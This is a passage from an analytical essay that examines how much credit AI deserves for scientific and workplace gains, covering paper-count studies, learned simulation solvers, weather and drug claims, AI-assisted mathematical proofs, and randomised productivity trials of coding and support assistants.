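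The bigger problem is that the recall covers only papers whose abstracts show that they used AI. When Castro-Torres and colleagues applied a similar procedure to the methods sections of 347,522 papers in the journal *PLOS ONE*, they found AI use in 7.6% of the papers, compared with 2.1% when they used the abstracts. They did not check the methods-section results for false positives, but the gap suggests that most papers using AI in that journal do not mention it in the abstract. Hao and colleagues' classifier also uses only titles and abstracts, so it probably misses many papers for the same reason.

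The published percentages also cover different years. Hao and colleagues' 0.75% is an average over 45 years, including decades when very few scientists used AI, so it should not be compared directly with a figure for 2022 or 2024. The definitions are easier to compare if we consider how each would probably classify the same four papers.

| | Hao | Bianchini | OECD | Duede | Castro-Torres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
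| A chemist summarises measurements with principal component analysis | Possibly | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| A philosopher criticises machine learning | Outside its scope | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| A biologist mentions a neural network only in the methods section | Unlikely | No | Unlikely | No | No |
| A physicist drafts a paper with a chatbot and does not mention it | No | No | No | No | No |

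### Whether AI explains the extra papers

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot fully identify the causal linkage" between using AI and scientific impact. But they also make a causal claim in their discussion section, where they write that AI "helps individual scientists publish 3.02 times more papers".

One reason for doubt is that anyone who has published a flagged paper counts as an AI scientist in the career data, which gives prolific authors more chances to qualify. Suppose that AI has no effect on output and that every paper has the same 0.75% chance of being flagged. Of 1,000 scientists with equally long careers, 900 write 5 papers each and 100 write 50. Someone with 5 papers has a 3.7% chance of being flagged at least once, and someone with 50 has a 31% chance. The flagged scientists would average about 27 papers and the others about 8, a ratio of 3.2.

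The example shows that a threefold difference is not, by itself, evidence that AI helped anyone. Its paper counts are invented, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the real ratio arises this way. Every co-author of a flagged paper is also labelled an AI scientist, including those who had nothing to do with the AI, so a paper flagged by mistake gives all its authors the label.

Comparing only scientists with long careers reduces the gap but does not remove it. Among those who had published every year for at least ten years, AI users wrote 2.41 times as many papers a year as the others and received 4.31 times as many citations. But even in this group, scientists who publish more have more chances to be flagged as AI users.

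A better test in the study compares scientists with similar early careers. Hao and colleagues matched 11,019 scientists who began using AI in their third year with 1,926 who never used it but had received similar numbers of citations in their first three years. By the tenth year, the AI users were receiving 24% more citations a year. In a similar comparison of scientists matched on early output, AI users were publishing 9.6% more papers a year. The researchers found the same pattern among scientists who began using AI in their fifth year.

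The headline ratios correspond to 202% more papers and 384% more citations. The difference between 202% and 9.6% suggests that most of the headline gap comes from who adopts AI rather than from what AI does for them. It is not an exact measure of selection, because the matched scientists are a small and unusual group.

The matching deals with the possibility that AI users were already ahead, but Hao and colleagues do not describe matching on field, university, funding or programming skill. Joining a large, well-funded laboratory in the third year, for example, could lead a student both to start using AI and to publish more. The comparison group also includes only people who never had a flagged paper. Scientists who became very prolific after the third year were more likely to have one and so be excluded. Their exclusion would lower the group's average output and make AI look more useful than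 it was.

Gao and Wang (2023), in *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research*, compared researchers with their own earlier records. They identified AI work by its vocabulary in a database of 74.6 million papers published up to 2019. The share of a researcher's papers that became highly cited tended to rise immediately after they began working with AI. This comparison removes lasting differences in ability between people, but not other changes that happened when they started using AI, such as a new collaborator or a move to a fashionable subject. They describe their analyses as correlational.

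Computing power is another possible cause. Bianchini and colleagues estimated how likely papers in the most-cited 1% were to introduce a new term that later papers took up. They adjusted for the authors' earlier citations and the prestige of their journals and institutions. The probability was about 5% for papers that used neither AI nor a supercomputer, modestly higher for those that used one of them, and 16% for those that used both. A study that recorded only AI use would credit AI with the whole advantage of the combination. Bianchini and colleagues caution that more capable researchers and elite institutions may adopt both technologies earlier.

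### More papers and more knowledge

Even if AI does lead scientists to publish more papers, knowledge may not grow as much. Hao and colleagues found that papers citing the same AI paper cite one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They also found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics, and concluded that AI draws scientists towards popular problems with plenty of data. Part of that narrowness may come from the classifier, which selects papers for their similar wording.

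Retractions are another sign that paper counts can mislead. In dentistry, for example, Castro-Torres and colleagues estimate 0.92 retractions per 1,000 papers that use AI and 0.44 per 1,000 that use other methods. Retraction rates were also higher for papers that use AI throughout the social sciences and humanities, but not in most of the physical sciences and engineering. Retractions are too rare to offset a large rise in output, though journals retract only some bad papers.

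Most of this evidence concerns older kinds of AI. Of the 41.3 million papers in Hao and colleagues' study, 4.8 million date from 2023 or later. The study found that AI users become team leaders 1.37 years sooner, but this result excludes everyone still publishing after 2022, because their careers were unfinished. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so the result provides almost no evidence about generative AI.

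Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied scientists' use of large language models, using data from three major repositories of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. They report that the models help scientists produce manuscripts faster and lower barriers for those who are not native English speakers. They also warn that complex language is becoming an unreliable sign of a paper's quality.

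If language models do speed up writing, comparisons like Hao and colleagues' will increasingly understate the benefit of AI. A scientist who writes faster with a chatbot, but never mentions AI in a title or abstract, counts as a non-user. The extra papers raise the average output of non-users, which shrinks the measured gap between them and users.

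## Scientific results credited to AI: simulations, drugs and mathematics

Counting papers cannot show whether AI has helped scientists discover anything. Individual results are a better test, because people can compare a fast simulation with the best existing software, a drug with other drugs, and a proof with what mathematicians already knew. Several well-known claims about AI in science went wrong because people made these comparisons badly or not at all.

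### Simulations and slow competitors

To predict how air will flow past a wing, engineers solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as speed and pressure vary over space and time. Conventional software, called a solver, divides the space into cells and calculates the flow in each cell, one short time step after another. A learned solver replaces some or all of this calculation with a neural network, which researchers usually train on the output of a conventional solver.

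Conventional solvers can trade accuracy for speed. In a two-dimensional simulation, doubling the width of the cells cuts their number to a quarter and usually allows time steps twice as long, so the work falls by a factor of eight. Making the cells eight times as wide reduces the work by a factor of 8 × 8 × 8, or 512. A researcher who compared the fine and coarse simulations without considering accuracy could report a 512-fold speedup from the same solver.

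Differences in accuracy and hardware can produce most of a reported speed-up. Suppose a conventional solver takes 1,000 seconds on an ordinary processor and a learned solver takes 1 second on a modern graphics chip, for a reported speed-up of 1,000. But the learned solver is less accurate, and the conventional one could match its accuracy in 50 seconds, or in 5 seconds on the same graphics chip. The lower accuracy then accounts for a factor of 20, the chip for a factor of 10 and machine learning for a factor of 5. If a better conventional method could reach the same accuracy in half a second, the learned solver would be slower.

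A baseline is the method that researchers compare a new one with, and a weak baseline is one that performs worse than it should. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 82 articles that compared machine-learning solvers with conventional ones on equations related to fluids. In 76 of these articles, researchers reported that the machine-learning solver outperformed the conventional one. McGreivy and Hakim checked whether each of the 76 compared the solvers at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether the conventional method was efficient for that equation. They concluded that 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, 2 might have done so, and 14 made fair comparisons.

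They also reran ten of the results with stronger baselines. The conventional solver won in seven cases. The table gives five of the ten.

| Problem | Original result for the learned solver | Result against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow in two dimensions (first article) | about 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Fluid flow in two dimensions (second article) | 80 times faster | slightly slower |
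| A substance carried along by a flow | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, a simplified model of flow | about 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation, often used to calculate pressure | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The ten reruns mostly covered highly cited articles on simple problems, so they do not show how often learned solvers would lose in general. The 79% also depends on two specialists' judgement about which conventional methods are efficient, although they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure. Their review does contain evidence of real gains. Three of the 14 articles with fair comparisons reported numerical speed-ups, which ranged from 2 to 5 times.

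Researchers also tend to leave out unfavourable comparisons. McGreivy and Hakim found that 80% of the 76 articles reporting a win mentioned speed or computing requirements relative to conventional methods in the abstract. Only 8% did so among 60 randomly chosen articles about physics-informed neural networks, a kind of learned solver that is much slower than conventional methods on such problems.

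Even a fairly measured speed-up usually leaves out the time spent on training. In the invented example, suppose the researchers first spent 100,000 seconds on the graphics chip running 1,000 accurate simulations, at 100 seconds each, to produce training data. Each use of the learned solver saves 4 seconds, so they would have to use it 25,000 times to make up the time spent on the data alone. A designer testing millions of wing shapes might easily do that, but someone who needs a few hundred simulations would lose time.

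McGreivy and Hakim stopped searching for articles in April 2023 and excluded weather forecasting. Their percentages describe how researchers reported early learned solvers and can't be applied to newer ones.

### Weather, proteins and bigger computers

Conventional simulations also improve when their users buy faster computers. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) measures this for several applications, including weather forecasts by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The average error of NOAA's three-day temperature forecasts fell by a third of a degree Fahrenheit with each tenfold increase in the agency's computing power. The error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017, which at that rate corresponds to more than eight tenfold increases.

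Forecasters use computing power to divide the atmosphere into smaller blocks, represent more physical processes, and run a forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions, none of which requires a neural network. Anyone who credited AI with all the improvement in forecasts since the 1970s would be including decades of gains from supercomputers, satellites and better physical models.

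The evidence on proteins is much thinner. A protein is a chain of molecules that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which biologists want to predict from the chain. Thompson and colleagues used scores from CASP, a regular contest in which 100 means that a prediction matches the real structure. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 6.7 points. But after reviewing about 200 publications, they could find or estimate the computing power behind only five models. Two of these were versions of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system. They had to estimate the first version's computing power from that of another program. AlphaFold 2 used a new design as well as a lot of computing power, and five models are too few to separate the two effects.

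Thompson and colleagues also calculated that computing power explains 73–94% of the variation in performance for weather and 87% for proteins. These percentages aren't shares of the credit, because observations and forecasting methods improved over the same decades as computing power. When a calculation includes only computing power, its result also reflects the improvements that happened alongside it. Thompson and colleagues argue that the link is causal because engineers test it directly, for instance by letting a forecast run for longer than usual. Such tests show that computing power helps, but not that it produced nine-tenths of the improvement.

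In their analysis of chess programs, computing power explains 88% of the variation in strength, leaving 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. Yet they also cite a study which found that a modern chess program could have matched Garry Kasparov, then world champion, on a 1994 desktop computer. Deep Blue reached that level several years later, with far more computing power. Better algorithms could therefore have replaced much of that computing power, which is hard to see from the 12% figure.

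AI weather models have improved forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running its AI model, AIFS, alongside its physical model in February 2025. It reported that AIFS beat leading physical models on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. The baseline is strong, because ECMWF's own physical model is among the best in the world. Better forecasts are usually explained by larger supercomputers, but this gain came with less computing per forecast.

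AIFS still depends on physical models. Its main training data is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produces by running a physical model over past decades and correcting it with observations. This fills in places and times that nobody measured. Each AIFS forecast also starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere that the physical system helps to produce. The energy comparison also leaves out the energy used to produce the reanalysis, though this matters less than in the solver example because ECMWF made the reanalysis for many users.

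NOAA introduced its own AI weather models in December 2025, along with a system that pools AI and physical forecasts. In NOAA's early tests, the pooled forecasts were better than those from either kind of model alone. Dividing the credit for that result would require a convention like the Shapley value, since each kind of model currently adds something the other lacks.

### What "AI-discovered" means for a drug

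Drug companies use the label "AI-discovered" for several kinds of work. *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development* lists AI-discovered small molecules, vaccines, antibodies, molecules with AI-discovered targets, and repurposed drugs. The contribution of AI can be very different:

- **Choosing a target.** AI suggests which protein or other part of the body's chemistry a drug should act on. Chemists may then find the molecule by conventional methods.
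- **Finding or designing a molecule.** AI proposes a compound, antibody or vaccine, often for a target that biologists already understood.
- **Repurposing.** AI suggests that an existing drug might treat a different disease.

AI's contribution to drug discovery has to be judged differently for each use. It depends on whether biologists would have chosen a new target anyway, or whether chemists would have found an equally good molecule, and how long they would have taken. A company that uses AI to repurpose an old drug starts with a compound that someone else invented and may already have tested in people.

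The best-known evidence that AI produces better drugs is *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), a study from the consulting firm BCG. It reported that 80–90% of drugs from "AI-native" biotechnology companies succeeded in Phase I, the first stage of testing in people. Health Tech World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024) compared this with an average of 40–65% for human-discovered drugs.

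The rate comes from 24 drugs, of which 21 (87.5%) succeeded. With so few drugs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 97%, and its lower end is only just above the top of the historical range. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, provided that the 24 drugs are otherwise comparable with those behind the historical average.

Some of the 24 AI drugs that had finished Phase I by 2023 may have been repurposed. Repurposed drugs dominated the AI pipeline before 2020 and still made up about 15% of it in 2023. The share among the 24 could be higher, because those drugs entered trials earlier. A drug that people already take safely should be more likely to pass another early safety trial. But suppose that 6 of the 24 were repurposed and all 6 passed. The pass rate would then fall only from 21 out of 24 (88%) to 15 out of 18 (83%) when they are excluded, so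 repurposing would explain only a small part of the gap in pass rates between AI drugs and others.

Knowing that a drug came from an AI-native company, meaning one built around AI, also does not show how much AI contributed to it. Such a company might favour well-understood targets, where any method would do well, and this would make AI's advantage look larger than it is. Large drug companies use AI too, and their successes can raise the average for supposedly human-discovered drugs, which would make AI's advantage look smaller than it is.

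Phase I mainly tests whether a drug is safe and what dose people can tolerate. The study presents the high Phase I success rate as evidence that AI is good at finding molecules with drug-like properties, which is reasonable. Phase II usually provides the first substantial evidence of whether a drug works against the disease. The success rate there was about 40%, similar to the historical average, on an even smaller sample. If both rates held, about 35% of the drugs entering Phase I would get through Phase II (0.875 × 0.40). AI might be improving the chemistry of drugs without yet improving the choice of which biological process to change.

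The drug rentosertib will provide a stronger test. Insilico Medicine announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of the drug, a potential treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. The company says it used AI both to identify the target and to design the molecule, so "AI-discovered" is a fairer description here than for a repurposed drug. It also calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI.

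The trial will compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't. If those who take it do better, that will establish that the drug works, but not how long chemists would have needed to find a similar one without AI, or whether AI makes successful drugs more common. Answering the last question will take results from many drugs, including ones that fail.

### Solved problems and problems marked "open"

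In mathematics the counterfactual can be clearer, because a theorem either was already in the literature or was not, though finding out which is hard. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems in papers and letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that marks each one as open or solved.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. "Open" on his site roughly meant that at least one mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and found none.

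Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, the mathematicians who ran the searches, give a more accurate account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They write that the model found published solutions to ten problems not marked as solved, and partial progress on ten others. This was useful because mathematicians had been wasting time on problems that were already solved. Weil had described this improvement in literature search as new mathematics.

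A larger experiment two months later shows how much the count depends on what qualifies as a solution. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a Google DeepMind research system on the 700 problems then marked as open. The system's own checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Human graders set aside 12 as ambiguous and reached these verdicts on the other 200:

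| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---:|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct, using a solution the system found in the literature | 5 |
| Correct, but people later found an earlier solution | 3 |
| Correct and apparently new, for part of a problem | 3 |
| Correct and apparently new, for the whole problem | 2 |

The same experiment could support a claim of 63 correct answers, 13 problems settled, 5 new results or 2 new complete solutions. Feng and colleagues emphasised the failures as well as the successes. Their longest and hardest step was checking whether the solutions were already known and whether they addressed the intended problem, during which the number of apparently new results fell from 9 to 5. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* later gave the split as four problems solved and nine old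 solutions found, which may reflect a further correction.

Feng and colleagues did not think any of the five new results would make a research paper by itself. They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying its source. Checking the logic of a proof cannot detect this. They found no sign in their records that the system had copied the three rediscovered solutions directly, but the ideas could have come from its training data.

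### Two results that were new

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a much more important Erdős conjecture. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives almost 2*n*. By scaling the grid differently, Erdős obtained about

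*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

pairs, where *c* is a positive constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. To disprove this, someone had to find arrangements of more and more points in which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

The model found such arrangements with tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Nine mathematicians checked the argument, published a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), and attributed the result to OpenAI's model. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close to that".

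This time, no earlier paper contained the result. The conjecture had stood for almost 80 years, and most mathematicians had believed it was true. People substantially improved the model's result within weeks, and four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. Crediting people with these later advances does not diminish the model's original contribution.

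The second result concerns the Jacobian conjecture. A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, no two points that are close enough together land on the same spot. The conjecture held that a polynomial map whose determinant is never zero must also be reversible as a whole, so that no two points anywhere land on the same spot.

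In July 2026 mathematicians used Anthropic's model Claude Fable to find a counterexample in three dimensions:

*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ( (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),
*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),
2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z* )

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who knows some algebra can check this by substitution. For the first point, every term containing *x* or *y* is zero, leaving only *z*, which is −1/4.

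Finding the map was far harder than checking it. Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that more than a thousand terms in the determinant have to cancel, far more than the number of freely adjustable coefficients. He thinks a brute-force search is highly unlikely to have found the map, so computing speed alone is a poor explanation for the discovery.

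When Levent Alpöge announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the counterexample, according to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026). Ramos and colleagues then verified the result with a proof assistant, which is software that checks every logical step. AI's contribution is well established, but saying "AI disproved the conjecture" leaves out Mathew's part.

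### Keeping a record of who did what

After the dispute over GPT-5, Tao started a public wiki to track AI's contributions to the Erdős problems, sorted by the kind of help AI gave. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts the problems in each category as of 30 June 2026, the date of the wiki's last data.

| Category | Problems | What it means |
|---|---:|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | Little human involvement; no similar earlier work found |
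| AI alongside literature | 24 | Little human involvement; similar work found afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | Little human involvement; similar work known beforehand |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | Significant human involvement |
| Literature search | 77 | AI searched for earlier or related work |
| Formalisation | 184 | AI helped put a proof or result into a form a computer can check |
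| Rewriting | 9 | AI helped with the wording or explanation |
| Computation | 3 | AI helped with calculations |

The first three categories contain up to 118 problems, but only 57 of them are in the standalone category. Someone who ignored the literature could therefore report about twice as many independent AI results. Adding up the whole table would inflate the count further, because one problem can appear in several categories and formalising a known proof does not solve anything new. The entries also include partial, incorrect and unverified results.

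The categories can change as people find older papers. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, then an undergraduate, posted what he believed was the first solution to an Erdős problem found entirely by a language model. A few hours later, another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Finding more such papers could reduce the figure of 57.

A success rate also can't be calculated from the wiki, because it doesn't record how many problems people tried. Some companies do give that number. Quanta Magazine reports that a second Google DeepMind team solved 9 of 353 open problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. In October 2026 OpenAI published 719 mathematical manuscripts. Jiang and colleagues report that these fall into 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model and selected what to publish. Dividing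 719 by 4,000 would give a misleading success rate, since several manuscripts can cover the same result. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the manuscripts because of a shared sign error.

Credit can remain unsettled even when a computer has checked the proof. In September 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof and a 166-page manuscript for a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow. According to the manuscript, a fluid obeying these equations can start at rest, be pushed by a smooth force and reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Jiang and colleagues relay OpenAI's report that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. The mathematicians Buckmaster and Alpöge had related work on a similar set of equations at around the same time. In September the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the Navier–Stokes problem, called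 the problem "apparently" settled and said it would take its time evaluating the result and assigning credit.

People can also get credit for ideas that came from AI. Wouter van Doorn, a customer-service worker and one of the most active contributors to Bloom's site, told Quanta Magazine that many of his recent papers "should be mostly credited to AI". He studies a model's ideas, simplifies and generalises them, and writes proofs he considers easier to read. A count by author name would credit all of that work to him.

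## What productivity studies of workers and firms measure

No record shows how much an employee would have got done last month without AI, so economists have to estimate it. The most reliable way is to give AI to a randomly chosen group of workers and compare them with the rest, because random selection makes the two groups similar in skill and motivation. Where employers decide who gets AI first, researchers have to adjust for differences between the groups. In surveys, researchers ask workers or managers how much they think AI has helped.

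The studies also measure different things, including tasks finished, hours spent, lines of code and company revenue. AI can change each by a different amount, even for the same worker.

### Random assignment at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed experiments with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Between 2022 and 2023, each company gave randomly chosen developers early access to GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as they type. The researchers counted the pull requests each developer completed per week. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before accepting.

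Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks. The researchers therefore compared the randomly assigned groups as a whole, then scaled up the difference to allow for low use. Comparing users with non-users would have undone the randomisation, because keen developers may differ from the others. Suppose the offer raises a group's average output by 10%, and 40% of the group use Copilot because of it. The average effect on those users is then 10 ÷ 0.4, or 25%, provided the offer makes no difference to anyone else.

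The table compares these results with estimates that use data from the same companies but ignore the random assignment. Those estimates compare the same developers before and after they chose to start using Copilot. The 95% confidence intervals come from the published standard errors.

| Company | Gain in pull requests, using random assignment | Gain, ignoring random assignment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | 27% (2% to 53%) | 8% |
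| Accenture | 18% (−19% to 55%) | 53% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 54% (−30% to 138%) | 2% |
| Combined | 26% (6% to 46%) | 6% |

The combined result is good evidence that Copilot increased the number of pull requests, but weak evidence of how much. Output varies so much between developers and from week to week that the margin of error is wide even with thousands of participants. Accenture abandoned another experiment after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Including its incomplete data lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

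The last column shows why random assignment matters. Simply comparing developers before and after they adopted Copilot would have produced an estimate about three times the experimental gain at Accenture, but less than a third of it at Microsoft. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since the intervals are wide. But the before-and-after method also looks misleadingly precise, because its combined estimate has a standard error of only 1.7 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for the experiments.

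A pull request is also an imperfect unit of output, because a developer can split the same work into several smaller ones. Cui and colleagues argue that each company's habits keep the typical size fairly stable. They found that developers using Copilot compiled their code 38% more often, which could mean more work or more trial and error. At Accenture, the share of compilations that succeeded fell.

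### An AI assistant for customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines, answering technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. An assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested replies and linked to relevant documents, and agents could ignore its suggestions. The company introduced the assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021 and gave it to 1,636 of the agents.

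Managers chose who received the AI assistant and when, so the agents who had it differed from those who didn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could adjust for much of this because agents on the same team started at different times, and their estimate of the gain shrinks as the comparison improves.

| Comparison | Extra problems solved per hour | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agents with the assistant and agents who never had it | 0.8 | 47% |
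| Agents after and before they received it | 0.5 | 25% |
| Adjusting for date and location | 0.47 | 24% |
| Also adjusting for each agent's usual performance and experience | 0.30 | 15% |

Someone who compared the raw averages would credit AI with three times the gain in the last row. Part of the difference exists because managers gave the assistant to agents who were already solving more problems. Agents also improve with experience, whether or not they have AI.

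Another defensible estimate is higher than 15%. To reduce the effect of managers' choices, the researchers also estimated the gain using the date when the first member of an agent's team received the assistant. They found a gain of 0.55 problems per hour, or about 28%. A randomised pilot with about 50 agents gave results similar to the main estimate, but the researchers had no record of who was in its control group, so they had to compare the pilot's AI users with all the other agents who lacked access.

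The faster work doesn't seem to have made the service worse. Customer satisfaction barely changed, and the share of problems solved rose by a statistically insignificant 1.3 percentage points. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained most, around 30%, while the best agents became slightly faster and their quality fell a little. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found a related pattern at the Chinese company Alibaba, where the lowest-performing fifth of customer-service agents followed AI suggestions 39% of the time and the highest-performing fifth 18% of the time.

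The best agents also contributed to the gain, because the assistant's developer gave extra weight to their past chats when training it. The assistant was therefore partly passing the company's own expertise on to new agents. During software outages, agents who had used the assistant still worked faster than they had before receiving it, which suggests that they had learned from it. The study compares having the assistant with not having it, and nobody tested whether better training in the top agents' methods could have achieved part of the same gain.

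### Slower with AI, but convinced they were faster

In early 2025 the research group METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, ran a trial designed to avoid the problems with counting pull requests (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Because the developers had already defined the tasks, splitting up the work or writing longer code could not make AI look better.

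The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted larger time savings than the developers did.

The trial was small, and its result applies to an unusual setting. The projects were mature, averaging more than a million lines of code, and the developers knew them well enough to work quickly without help. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. An earlier trial at Google, reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), estimated that AI reduced the time 96 engineers needed for a set task by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval.

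METR's 19% result applies to the tools of early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7. The group began another experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task times by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

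These later estimates are probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI, and one completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction.

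Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. AI cuts the total from 36 hours to 18, but if the developer keeps the long task out of the experiment, the researchers will find no effect.

Measuring time had also become harder, since developers often worked on something else while an AI agent finished a task. METR concluded that its data gave only very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up, and decided to change the study's design. It is considering shorter experiments with better pay, and giving developers fixed tasks instead of letting them choose. It could also assign some developers to use AI for all their work and others for none. That would stop participants from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts might agree to take part.

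### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Even a perfect measurement of time would leave a problem, because people change what they work on once they have AI. In May 2026, METR separated three measures of "uplift", the factor by which AI raises productivity:

- **Uplift on old tasks** is how much faster people can do the work they did before they had AI.
- **Uplift on new tasks** is how much faster they can do the work they choose now than if they had to do that same work without AI.
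- **Uplift in value** is how much more valuable their work has become for the same number of hours.

In METR's example, an engineer writes documents and makes changes to code. A document takes an hour with or without AI, while a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of the work is √(documents × code changes), which is highest when the engineer spends half the time on each activity, however long each task takes. In a ten-hour day, the engineer therefore produces five documents and one code change without AI, or five of each with it.

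| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time for the old tasks (5 documents, 1 code change) | 10 hours | 6 hours | 1.67 |
| Value of a day's work | √(5 × 1) = 2.24 | √(5 × 5) = 5 | 2.24 |
| Time for the new tasks (5 documents, 5 code changes) | 30 hours | 10 hours | 3 |

All three figures are correct. The old-task figure is too low as a measure of value because it ignores the benefit of switching to work that AI makes cheaper. The new-task figure is too high because, without AI, the engineer would never have spent 25 hours on five code changes. The value figure lies between the other two if people choose their tasks to produce the most value and judge correctly where AI helps, though METR's own trial gives reason to doubt that they always do.

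The gap can become very large when AI makes a task almost effortless. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something people do only because AI has made it easy. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the group, gives the example of colleagues who redo a project's whole statistical analysis just to make one check. That might have taken a week by hand, but nobody would have spent a week on it, so AI did not really save them a week.

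The same problem affects estimates from chatbot records. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory, researchers at Anthropic, that the company's chatbot Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time these tasks took by about 80%, a fivefold speed-up. The estimate is 0.11 × ln 5, or roughly 0.17. But the 80% comes from the requests people brought to Claude. An office worker may use Claude for the memos it drafts well and write the rest themselves, so the same saving need not apply to all their memos.

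In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, and found a similar difference between speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Three differently worded questions about the value of their work gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents answered tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

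### Code written by Claude

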